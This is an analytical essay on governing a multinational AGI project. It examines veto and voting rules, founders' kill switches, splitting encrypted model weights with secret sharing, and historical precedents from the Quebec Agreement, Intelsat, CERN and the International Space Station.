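That brake would be weak on an AI project. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no exit clause, and adding one would help partners only if it also specified what they could take with them. The organisation would own the models, and a country that left and trained its own frontier model without permission would lose access to trade in AI products. The United States could leave much more easily, since half of the computers would be on American soil and the companies doing the work would probably be American. Daßler and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could include special penalties for powerful members, which seems sensible here,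 although someone would have to enforce them.

Collecting penalties is part of a wider problem, because nobody can force a sovereign state to accept the result of a vote. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model this with a joint action that works only if every member takes part. In one of their examples, the action is worth 1 to each of two countries and costs one of them 0.5 and the other 1.2. The joint gain would be 0.3, but the second country would lose 0.2. It will take part only if it expects to gain more than that from later votes that go its way. In the model, some form of majority rule is best when countries care enough about the future. When they care less, the best workable rule is unanimity, under which no country has to act against its own interest. At intermediate levels of concern, unanimity is best for high-stakes questions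 and majority rule for the rest.

This appears to support giving partners a veto over the most dangerous steps, but in the model a country gains nothing by going ahead alone. A host with the chips, the engineers and the weights might gain a great deal by deploying an AI system that its partners had vetoed. It would then have a reason to break the unanimity rule too, and the strongest reason when the stakes were highest. Partners have looked to equipment because it might stop a host that ignores the vote.

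### Kill switches

If the leader of each founding member could use the Intelsat plan's kill switches without the others' agreement, any one of them could override the voting rule. New Zealand, for example, could lose a vote on deployment by eight to one and then shut the project down.

Leech discusses a similar case, a fire alarm that any member of a group can set off. Each member has total power to start the alarm but very little power to prevent it, just 1 in 511 for a group of nine. Likewise, the project could keep running only while all nine founders left their switches alone. Each founder would in effect have a veto over keeping the project running, although the organisation's voting rule requires four partners to block anything.

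Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". The United States would have reason to worry about mistaken shutdowns as well as malicious ones. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance per year of using its switch without good cause, independently of the others. If one founder can act alone, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 17% a year. If two must act together, the chance falls to 1.3%, and if three must, to about 0.06%. The real figures for two and three would be higher, because the same false intelligence report could reach several founders at once.

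A switch that matched the voting rule would work for the United States alone or for any four partners together. That would remove the contradiction, but four leaders would have to agree quickly in an emergency. The founders could add a second switch that let any one of them pause the project for a few hours while the others decided.

Under a milder alternative suggested in the footnote, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought the others had broken the agreement. If ownership followed the founders' equity, an average partner would have about 3% of the chips, and all eight together would have 22%. Destroying them would be an expensive way to protest, and the United States could continue with the other 78%.

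*Taking control* (2023) proposes a multinational AGI consortium with its own kill switch to halt development or withdraw a model in an emergency. If the consortium's governing body controlled the switch, no member would gain a veto in addition to its vote. Members would still depend on the consortium's staff to carry out an order to use the switch, and on the state hosting the data centres not to stop them. A switch held by a partner has the same weakness, since the host's engineers could disconnect it.

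### Splitting the weights

The plan's other physical safeguard is to split the encrypted weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one possible method. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, so the founders would probably encrypt the file and split only the key, a long random number.

Suppose, for example, that the key is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The line *y* = 5 + 3*x* has heights 8, 11 and 14 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and each person gets one of these points. The first and third people can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at *x* = 0 must be 5. Someone who knows only one point can't tell which line it came from.

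With nine founders and a threshold of six, the method works as follows:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a key *s*.
2. It picks five random numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₅, and uses them to define a curve, *f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵.
3. It gives the first founder *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9), then deletes the key and the random numbers.
4. When six founders combine their shares, only one curve of this kind fits all six points. They calculate its value at *x* = 0, which is the key.
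5. Five founders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their five points.

Real systems do the arithmetic using remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a share doesn't narrow down the possible keys.

The mathematics is sound, but a plain six-of-nine split gives New Zealand and the United States equal power over the key. Of the 130 groups of founders large enough to recover the key, 37 don't include the United States. Six partners could therefore unlock the weights against the United States' wishes, although they could never outvote it. An easy fix is for the computer to make the key the sum of two numbers, give one to the United States, and split the other so that any five of the eight partners could recover it. The groups able to unlock the weights would then be the same 93 that can pass a major decision under the plan's summary.

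Encryption is much less useful once the model is running. The chips have to work with readable weights, so someone who controls the machines may be able to copy the weights from memory. After the founders unlocked a model for one approved purpose, the host could keep a copy and use it for other purposes without asking again. Requiring a new agreement every month wouldn't help, because the copy would need no key. The host might also be able to copy the weights during training, when they are readable and changing for weeks or months before there is a finished model to encrypt.

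Secure enclaves, which hide data from a machine's operator, could make copying harder. But the trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute involved only small systems, and a host government would have physical access to the machines for years. The RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. In this project, that help would come from the host government, which the partners want to guard against.

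Splitting the key would still make it harder for a thief to use a stolen backup, and it could keep a model locked after the board decided to shelve it. But the partners would have to trust that nobody had kept a readable copy from training, because the host can't prove that it has deleted every one.

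## What happened when partners had formal power over American strategic projects?

Two American-led projects gave other countries formal power over important decisions. Under a secret agreement of 1943, the United States could not use the atomic bomb without British consent. From 1964, a group of allies had votes in Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network under American management. Britain lost its veto in less than five years, while Intelsat's other members gained power over time.

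### The Quebec Agreement

Britain had an early lead in bomb research. In the 1941 Maud report, a British committee predicted that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. A year later, the country had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium isotopes, according to Brown's *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the early research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists join their project.

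Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Their agreement, which Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces, is only about a page long. Its main terms were:

- neither country would use the bomb against the other;
- neither would use it against a third party without the other's consent;
- neither would give a third party information about it without the other's consent;
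- the President would decide what share of any industrial or commercial benefits Britain received after the war;
- a Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the work.

Three of the committee's six members were American: Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Two were British, Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin, and one was a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe. In a letter of 19 August 1943, held at the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill told the Canadian prime minister that Roosevelt had accepted his suggestion to include Howe.

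The committee was to agree on the programme of work in both countries, review progress, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about how to interpret the agreement. The agreement contains no voting rule and puts the committee under the governments' control, so a majority of its members could hardly have forced either country to do anything.

Access to information depended on a person's job. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange all information, and scientists would do so with people working on the same part of the project. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the two sides would make special arrangements where these would help to finish the bomb sooner, subject to the committee's approval. *The British Nuclear Program and the United States* (2017), a student journal article, states that no British scientists could enter the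 American plants that produced plutonium.

Britain therefore had a veto over the bomb's use but no general right to learn how to build one. An ally on an AI project could end up in a similar position if its engineers helped with safety tests but never saw how the host trained the model.

The agreement had no end date, and its stated aim was to finish the bomb for common safety in "the present War". Neither side's legislature approved it. The US Congress didn't learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists a 1954 parliamentary paper containing the text.

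### Hyde Park, 1944

By early 1944, several of Churchill's advisers worried about what the bomb would do to relations with the Soviet Union. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) uses British archives to reconstruct their attempts to raise the matter. In March, Anderson wrote to Churchill that the choice was between international control of atomic energy and an arms race with the Soviets. He asked for permission to brief the War Cabinet, the ministers for the armed services and the Chiefs of Staff. Churchill refused, and wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin of the memo.

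Anderson and his colleagues then tried to make the case through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom they coached for a meeting with Churchill in May. Churchill barely let him speak. They next helped Bohr to see Roosevelt, hoping the President would raise the question with Churchill, and Bohr left thinking Roosevelt was sympathetic.

In September, Roosevelt and Churchill met at the President's home in Hyde Park, New York, and rejected the idea of any international agreement on the bomb's "control and use". In their memorandum, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they also wrote that the two countries might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against Japan, and should warn the Japanese that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) They also ordered enquiries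 into Bohr to make sure he wasn't leaking information to the Russians.

The memorandum made Britain a stronger promise than the Quebec Agreement did. Full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper the United States could not end it alone. But Britain was poorly placed to enforce this. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible for the bomb had no authenticated copy of the memorandum he and Churchill had initialled, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

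### How Britain gave its consent

Hymans traces the British decision on the use of the bomb almost day by day:

| Date in 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, tells London that the Americans will soon need an answer |
| 2 May | Anderson replies and asks Churchill for his view |
| 21 May | Churchill answers, and Anderson drafts instructions for Wilson the same day |
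| 18 June | Churchill returns the draft with minor changes |
| 28 June | Wilson asks for final confirmation |
| 1 July | Churchill initials Wilson's note |
| 4 July | Wilson gives British consent at a meeting of the committee |

The process took 65 days, and for 47 of them Anderson was waiting for Churchill to answer a question or return a draft. The discussion in London was mainly about what form consent should take. The minutes of the 4 July meeting (U.S. Department of State, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1945) record British consent in three sentences, which do not mention targets, dates or a warning to Japan. Wilson said that his government concurred, and the committee "took note". The consent covered any number of attacks on Japan.

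Few people in Britain were in a position to object. The Chiefs of Staff did not know enough about the bomb to form a considered opinion. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister later that month and so had to share responsibility for the bombings, afterwards said he had known "absolutely nothing" about it.

The three advisers who did know had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, raised with Stimson, on his own initiative, the possibility of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Anderson was deeply concerned. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought in March 1945 that Britain could no longer intervene in the American debate. He was convinced that the Americans would make some proposal to prevent an arms race before they used the weapon, but they used it without making one.

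Historians disagree about why Churchill agreed so readily. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, think the government knew its opinion counted for little and hoped that being helpful would bring cooperation after the war. Others, such as Martin Sherwin, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans thinks Churchill didn't understand how important the bomb was until 22 July, when he received the full report of the first test. He had initialled Wilson's note three weeks earlier. There is some evidence for this view: Churchill was slow to reply, and on 18 July, after hearing that the test had succeeded, he suggested to President Truman that they soften the surrender terms. Hymans acknowledges that there is little solid evidence of Churchill's motives before the Potsdam conference in late July.

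Nobody tested the veto, so we can't know whether the Americans would have respected a British refusal. Hymans finds it hard to imagine that Britain could have stopped a determined United States. He thinks Britain's best chance came in 1944, when American ideas about the bomb were still unsettled and British advisers wanted to discuss them. The veto gave the Americans a good reason to listen then, but Churchill would not let his advisers have the discussion.

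The same thing could happen to an ally with a veto over an AI deployment. If secrecy rules allowed only its head of government and two or three advisers to see the papers, the decision could depend on whether one busy person understood them. This could weaken the veto even if the host did nothing to undermine it. An ally could reduce this risk by insisting, before it joined, that its own defence and scientific staff be able to read whatever its representative received.

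### Spies in the British Mission

Britain sent 19 scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed and built the atomic bomb. The first arrived in December 1943, according to the British Academy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British subject, was among those who came later. He joined the theoretical division, learned in detail how the plutonium bomb worked, and passed what he knew to the Soviet Union.

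Fuchs confessed in January 1950, at a bad time for Britain, following talks about closer atomic cooperation the previous autumn. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, covers what happened next under the heading "Fuchs and failure, 1950".

Americans also spied at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist in the US Army, both gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. Keeping the British out would not have kept the design secret, but it would have deprived the Soviets of probably their most valuable source there and made it harder for them to check what the others told them.

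The Americans had relied on British vetting of Fuchs. The host of an AI project could do its own vetting, though an ally might not like the host's security service questioning its representatives.

A spy could be useful without being a scientist. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), which record the opening of new talks that December, list the British diplomat Donald Maclean as one of the committee's secretaries. He was a Soviet agent, and he fled to Moscow in 1951. Although nobody could have built a bomb from the committee's papers, they dealt with the allocation of uranium, which was useful to anyone trying to estimate how many bombs the United States could make. An AI project's board papers would be similarly valuable if they listed its computing power and planned training runs.

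### How Britain lost the veto

Cooperation ran into trouble soon after the war. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* for October 1945 record Halifax telling the committee that Britain would set up its own atomic research establishment. In November, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a statement that they wanted "full and effective cooperation", but they turned out to mean different things by it.

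Gordon Arneson, a State Department adviser, later described the quarrel in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help designing them. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to this help because it had given up its domestic atomic projects during the war. Truman replied that the statement covered only basic science, and that he would not have signed it if anyone had told him it meant help with building reactors. American officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

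The third obstacle was the United Nations Charter, which requires members to register new treaties. Publicity might have upset the negotiations on international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the British proposed that the three countries just record their cooperation in the committee's minutes. The American members answered that this would change the basis of the Quebec Agreement and would therefore have to be reported too.

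In August 1946 the McMahon Act, the American law on atomic energy, strictly limited sharing atomic information with any foreign country. It made no exception for Britain, and Congress had no reason to make one because it didn't know about the Quebec Agreement. At least two legislators had heard of the agreement before the negotiations that ended it, though the exact number is unclear. James Forrestal writes in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, from November 1947, that Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had known of it "for some time".

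Britain still had uranium. Since 1944 Britain and the United States had bought ore together through a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, and from July 1946 they split new supplies equally. The British had no large plants yet, so their share piled up, reaching about 3,200 tons by late 1947, while the American programme ran short. Hymans credits joint control of the Trust with keeping the atomic relationship alive after the McMahon Act.

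The Americans wanted the ore and an end to the veto. Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, told the two senators that he would try to get both. Vandenberg said he was satisfied with this plan but would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if it failed. Britain badly needed this aid, which became the Marshall Plan. When the talks opened in December, Lovett told the British that he had moved the talks up to keep atomic energy out of the congressional debates on European recovery, which must have made the link to aid clear to them.

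In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), a draft of his testimony to Congress's atomic energy committee, Lovett recalls that the British delegation arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile. Halfway through the talks, they went home to consult their government and came back ready to agree. Lovett attributes this to American frankness about how much the West's security depended on American bomb production.

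The result, on 7 January 1948, was an informal arrangement called the modus vivendi. Britain gave up:

- its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb;
- its share of the Belgian Congo's uranium for two years, and 250 tons already on the way to Britain;
- most of its stockpile, apart from what it needed to run its existing projects.

In return, Britain kept the Combined Policy Committee and the joint purchasing of ore, and gained information exchanges in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The end of the Quebec Agreement also ended the President's right to set Britain's share of the commercial benefits.

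Lovett told the congressmen that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to persuade them to accept the arrangement. But Arneson also wrote, in a memorandum probably from 1953, that the United States still shared less than Britain would have liked. Lovett regarded raw materials as central to the negotiations, which suggests that Britain received what it did mainly for its ore. The veto had become an embarrassment that the Americans wanted to remove, and Britain got little for giving it up.

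The modus vivendi took the form of a minute of the Combined Policy Committee, a device the American members had rejected in 1946 when Britain proposed it. Lovett explained that the minute did not need the Senate's consent. It was enough to end Britain's veto, which two leaders had established by signing a secret paper.

### The exchange of 1958

In the early 1950s, British governments asked the Americans for a formal promise to consult them before using the atomic bomb. *Great Britain, the United States, and consultation* (Jones 2011) shows that Washington was determined to keep the decision to itself. But in January 1952 the two governments agreed that any emergency use of American air bases in Britain would be a joint decision.

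Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952. UK Defence Journal quotes the engineer Sir Leonard Owen, who thought the McMahon Act was "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to work independently. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That year, the Soviet launch of Sputnik made the Americans keener to pool scientific work with their allies.

In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange information about weapon design. The amended law reserved the most sensitive information for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and only Britain qualified. By then Britain had something to offer in return, and there was less reason to withhold what it had already worked out. The agreement didn't restore Britain's veto.

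This is a problem for plans in which partners give up their own frontier AI in exchange for governance seats. Britain regained access to American secrets largely because it had continued its own bomb program after cooperation ended. An AI partner that had closed its own laboratories would find it much harder to recover if the host later stopped sharing.

### Votes in Intelsat

The United States chose to share satellite communications though it could have gone ahead alone. In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and satellite communications was an area where America led the Soviet Union. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the government also wanted influence in developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private system that served only rich countries.

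Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. It was a private company, but the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under these agreements, Comsat would manage the satellite network and a committee of the members would govern it.

The members' votes depended on how much international telephone traffic they were expected to send by satellite. The formula favoured the United States, especially because it also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% between them, and all the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room.

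Forethought says that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, but reducing the initial share of 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%. The published initial share may be slightly too low, since a share of 61% would leave 50.6%. Either way, the aim was clearly to keep the United States above half.

The American share was enough for ordinary decisions. For fourteen important kinds of decision, the United States needed others to vote with it:

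| Type of decision | Votes needed on top of the American share | Who could supply them in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Nobody else needed |
| Fourteen important kinds | 12.5% | Some or all of the Europeans, with or without the others |
| Some of the fourteen, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5% | Enough of the Europeans, or Canada, Australia and Japan together |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, which was too little at first to replace the support of the Europeans, who had a little over 30%. After 60 days, it was enough for decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could delay these decisions, but they could block them beyond 60 days only if at least one of the three sided with them.

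The interim agreements also protected the Europeans by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the American share, so the United States could not meet the requirement alone however many votes it had. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, it would have needed less than seven more percentage points, which Canada, Australia and Japan could have provided from the first day. The draft treaty for an AGI project modelled on Intelsat uses the two-thirds rule.

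Most of the committee's decisions were unanimous. This could mean that members persuaded each other before they voted, which would suggest that the smaller ones had some influence, or that the smaller members saw no point in opposing a partner that had most of the votes and managed the network. The voting rule would at least have made the Americans consider what the Europeans would accept before they proposed a budget.

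Besides votes, members received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Companies from member countries could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment if their price and quality were competitive. A European engineer could therefore learn how the satellites worked, whereas British scientists during the war could not see how the Americans made plutonium. Military satellites were separate, however, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them.

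### Trading later control for speed

The interim agreements took only two years to negotiate after Congress passed the satellite law. The United States kept the talks small by leaving out developing countries and the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delay and demands for equal votes. It insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

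The interim agreements did commit the United States to call a conference to negotiate a permanent arrangement, in which every member would have a chance to contribute to policy. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could expect better terms then. American negotiators understood this and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

Forethought argues convincingly that Washington accepted the trade because the decisions it cared about most would come early. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and would work with simpler stations in poorer countries and on military deployments. Once Intelsat had adopted these and served the whole world, it mattered less who ran the network. Waiting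 was also risky, because new undersea cables due by 1966 might have made satellites unprofitable.

The plan worked well for the United States. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival network did not start until 1971 and remained small.

The second negotiation, which began in 1969, was slower. Members agreed on a text in 1971, after three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much of the network the country used, so the United States no longer had a majority by itself. Comsat had to hand over management to Intelsat by 1979. Members could set up regional satellite systems under an agreed procedure.

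They also created an Assembly with one vote for each state. According to the treaty text in Dipublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), the Assembly needed two thirds of those voting to decide a substantive question, but only a simple majority to decide a procedural one. A simple majority could also settle disputes over whether a question was procedural or substantive, so a narrow majority could have avoided the two-thirds rule by calling a question procedural.

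Small countries gained an equal vote mainly in the Assembly, which decided less than the Board of Governors. The Assembly could decide on amendments to the treaty, but it could mostly only give its views on general policy and long-term plans, and the treaty barred it from interfering in the work of the other bodies. The Board, whose members were chosen on the basis of investment, oversaw daily management.

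Intelsat later became less important as other satellite networks and fibre-optic cables competed with it. It became a private company in 2001, with the Cold War over and its richer members no longer supporting it.

### What the partners' power rested on

| | Atomic bomb | Intelsat | A national AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host needed from partners | Scientists during the war; uranium afterwards | Ground stations, radio frequencies and willing users | Chips, chip-making machines, researchers and perhaps markets |
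| How the host's position changed | It could soon build bombs without British help but still needed ore | Its lead shrank, as it expected | Its lead might shrink or grow |
| Military importance | The whole purpose | Significant, but the armed forces had their own satellites | Probably very high |
| Legal basis of the partners' rights | Secret agreement between two leaders | Published agreements, following an act of Congress | Depends on the plan |
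| What happened to the partners' rights | Britain gave up its veto in 1948 | The members' share of the votes grew in 1973 | |

Britain never refused its consent, and most Intelsat decisions were unanimous, so the two cases provide little evidence of how Washington would react if a partner blocked something it badly wanted.

In both the atomic and satellite projects, partners were best able to keep their formal rights when they controlled something the United States needed continuously. American officials wanted British-controlled uranium in 1947 because they expected to depend on imports until new methods reduced the need. The satellites were useful only if other countries kept their ground stations open. British bomb research, by contrast, lost most of its value to the Americans once they had it.

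Forethought argues that the United States depends more on allies for AGI than it did for satellites, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies are part of the chip supply chain. But a partner that had already delivered all the chips the host needed would be in much the same position as Britain after it had shipped its uranium ore. The partner would be safer supplying chips year by year, for as long as the host respected its seat, than promising them all in one agreement.

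The legal basis for a partner's role also matters, and an AI project could copy Intelsat fairly easily in this respect. Congress wrote the McMahon Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised, and the officials who later ended the veto saw it as an odd leftover from the war. In contrast, Congress debated the law that gave Comsat its role in an international system. Public legislation would not stop a future Congress from breaking a promise to partners, but legislators would at least know they were breaking it.

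Intelsat's bargain, in which the United States held control early and gave it up later, would be harder to copy in an AI project. The United States could accept those terms because the choices it cared about most came first. In an AI project, the most important choices, such as how to use AGI once it exists, would probably come late, when the host might also need its partners less. A promise to renegotiate after AGI would therefore be worth much less to a partner than the same promise was to the Europeans in 1964. A partner would do better to insist that any later change to the first agreement require the partners' consent.

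## What do joint scientific bodies show?

Governments have shared expensive scientific equipment since the 1950s, and have had to agree on who decides, who owns what, and what happens when relations between members break down. Four useful cases are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; the International Space Station; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, an American national laboratory near Chicago. These projects matter much less to national security than the atomic bomb did, but their basic rules are public, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested three of the four projects at once.

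### Members and observers at CERN

CERN belongs jointly to its member states. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each state one vote in the governing Council, although they pay roughly in proportion to national income. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting. A major new programme needs two thirds of all members, so any five of the twelve founders could have blocked a new accelerator, however little they paid. Admitting another state requires a unanimous vote.

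With some exceptions, a member can vote on a programme only if it takes part in it. An AI project might copy this rule to stop partners from voting on work they don't pay for. But the rule would also let the host put its most sensitive training runs into a separate programme and invite nobody to join.

The convention also forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government, and the Council can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds majority. On a national AI project, the engineers would work for the host. This difference in who controls the staff may matter more than the difference in voting rules, because CERN's Council can expect its own staff to carry out a decision that one large member dislikes.

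The United States and Japan are not members of CERN, but they became observers in the 1990s, when they agreed to help build the Large Hadron Collider. The American contribution was worth $531 million. Observer states can attend Council meetings and receive documents but take no part in decisions.

American physicists learn far more from working on CERN's experiments than their government learns from its place at the CERN Council. The CERN convention requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available, and bars it from military work. An observer on a secret AI project would not have these other sources of information. Even at CERN, a member state can withhold its own information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security.

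Russia was an observer too. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes, but let existing work continue for the time being. That June it said it intended to end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

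Russian institutes lost their place at CERN even though they had helped build the collider's detectors and had promised equipment for its upgrade. CERN had almost 33 months to find other suppliers between the suspension and the end of the agreement.

The Council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, differently. Russia pays most of the institute's budget, but other states are also members. The Council suspended the institute's observer status and new joint work, but in 2024 it decided not to end the cooperation agreement, despite Ukraine's objections. A physicist employed in Dubna could therefore stay on an experiment that a colleague from a Moscow institute had to leave. An ally's place on an AI project might likewise be safer if the ally held it through a group of states, though the Dubna institute still lost its observer access to the Council.

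### The chair's decision on the space station

The International Space Station is closer to an AI project with a host, because one partner leads it. The 1998 agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces, gives the United States the "lead role" in overall management and coordination. The other partners are Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that act as one partner. Supplying parts of the station gives them the right to use it and take part in its management. Each partner owns what it supplies, but owning a laboratory doesn't give it ownership of the data that others produce there.

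NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), an agreement between the American and European space agencies, describes how the partners decide on the station's operation:

1. A panel with one member from each partner tries to reach consensus.
2. If it fails, the question goes to the Multilateral Coordination Board, where every partner has a representative and NASA's is the chair.
3. If the board can't reach consensus "within the time required", the chair may decide.
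4. A partner that disagrees can ask for consultations. Until these settle the matter, it doesn't have to carry out the decision on its own parts of the station.
5. If the question is not mainly technical or about managing the programme, for instance because it is political, the chair can't decide it, and only consultations remain.

The board's rule doesn't specify who judges whether a question is political. On an AI project, the host could call an internal deployment a technical matter and let its chair decide, while an ally might consider it the project's most political decision. The ally would need to list such decisions in the agreement, or insist that a question counts as political whenever a member thinks it does.

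The right to delay carrying out a disputed decision is more useful than it may seem, but only to a partner with equipment or facilities it can withhold. NASA and ESA had a similar rule during the station's design. ESA could appeal against a decision by NASA's chair and wait for the result before changing its own equipment, while NASA could go ahead with changes to its own. If an ally owned one of an AI project's data centres, such a clause would let it refuse to run a disputed training job there, though the host could still run the job at home.

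ESA also receives a good deal of information through its liaison staff in NASA's station programme office, its part in selected reviews of the station's requirements and architecture, and the regular progress reports that NASA must send it. But the 1998 agreement requires partners to hand over technical data only when both sides consider it necessary, and never when the transfer would break a partner's own laws. If an AI project used the same wording, the host could withhold test results by denying that the ally needed them.

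Under the International Space Station agreement, each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own laboratory is peaceful. This clause followed a dispute in the 1980s over whether the Pentagon could do research on the station. Europe can keep military work out of its own laboratory but not out of the American one. A similar clause in an AI project would let an ally block military uses only on the computers it owned.

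A partner that wants to add new capability to the station must notify the others and get American agreement. It needs another partner's agreement only if the addition affects the operation of that partner's equipment. The station agreement gives partners no rights in additions they didn't help to provide. This rule would be even more awkward on an AI project, because a seat granted for one model would carry no authority over its successor.

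The withdrawal clause shows how seriously Washington took its dependence on one small partner. Canada supplied the station's robotic arm, which the agreement calls "an essential part". Like any partner, Canada may withdraw on a year's notice, but it alone must then give the United States whatever hardware, drawings, software and spare parts are needed to keep using the Canadian equipment. A withdrawal agreement that transferred the equipment itself would have to include compensation. A host that relied on an ally's chip-making machines might want the same promise, but the ally should be reluctant to make it, because it would gain little by threatening to leave once the host had the drawings and spare parts.

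Russia had a stronger position on the International Space Station than at CERN because the station needs regular pushes to stay in orbit, and Russian engines and fuel provide most of them. The Russian modules in turn use American electricity. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency said that it would leave the station after 2024, but the following year Russia agreed to stay until 2028. American and Russian astronauts continued to fly on each other's spacecraft throughout the war in Ukraine. Russia lost its non-voting place at CERN but kept its share in managing the station, which would be hard to run without Russia.

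### When NASA changed its plans

A partner that owns its parts of a joint project may still lose the project if another partner withdraws. In 1979 NASA and ESA agreed to send one spacecraft each over opposite poles of the Sun. To save money, NASA cancelled its spacecraft in February 1981 without consulting ESA, which had already committed much of its budget and had scientists with instruments on the American craft. European governments protested without success. ESA continued with a single spacecraft, later named Ulysses and launched in 1990, but it could hardly end the partnership because it still needed NASA to launch the spacecraft and supply its nuclear power source.

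The episode made Europeans wary when the United States invited them to join a space station, and they had good reason to want an agreement between governments as well as one between space agencies. They got one in 1988, but it did not protect them from American budget cuts. The 1998 version still makes each partner's financial obligations depend on "the availability of appropriated funds". A partner short of money must do its best to get more, and notify and consult the others.

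President Clinton ordered a cheaper space station design in early 1993. That June the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending the programme. The European and Japanese laboratories survived the redesign, but the partners complained that Washington had consulted them late and treated its own decisions as settled. They had similar complaints about Russia's entry. The American and Russian governments had agreed on the main lines of a joint station by September, and all the existing partners issued the formal invitation in December. The partners had a say in the terms on which Russia joined, but by then they had a lot to lose by objecting.

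The lunar Gateway is the most recent example. It was to be a small station orbiting the Moon, built as part of Artemis, the American programme to return astronauts there. On 24 March 2026 NASA announced that it would "pause Gateway in its current form" and build a base on the surface. It promised to repurpose suitable equipment and use the partners' commitments.

Five days earlier, ESA head Josef Aschbacher had told reporters that he could not comment on the new plan because he had not seen it yet, according to *NASA Convening Artemis International Partners Next Week* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA's Gateway partnerships in the face of 'Ignition'* notes that the announcement apparently surprised some partners despite NASA's "no surprises" policy. The Canadian company building Gateway's robotic arm was among those surprised.

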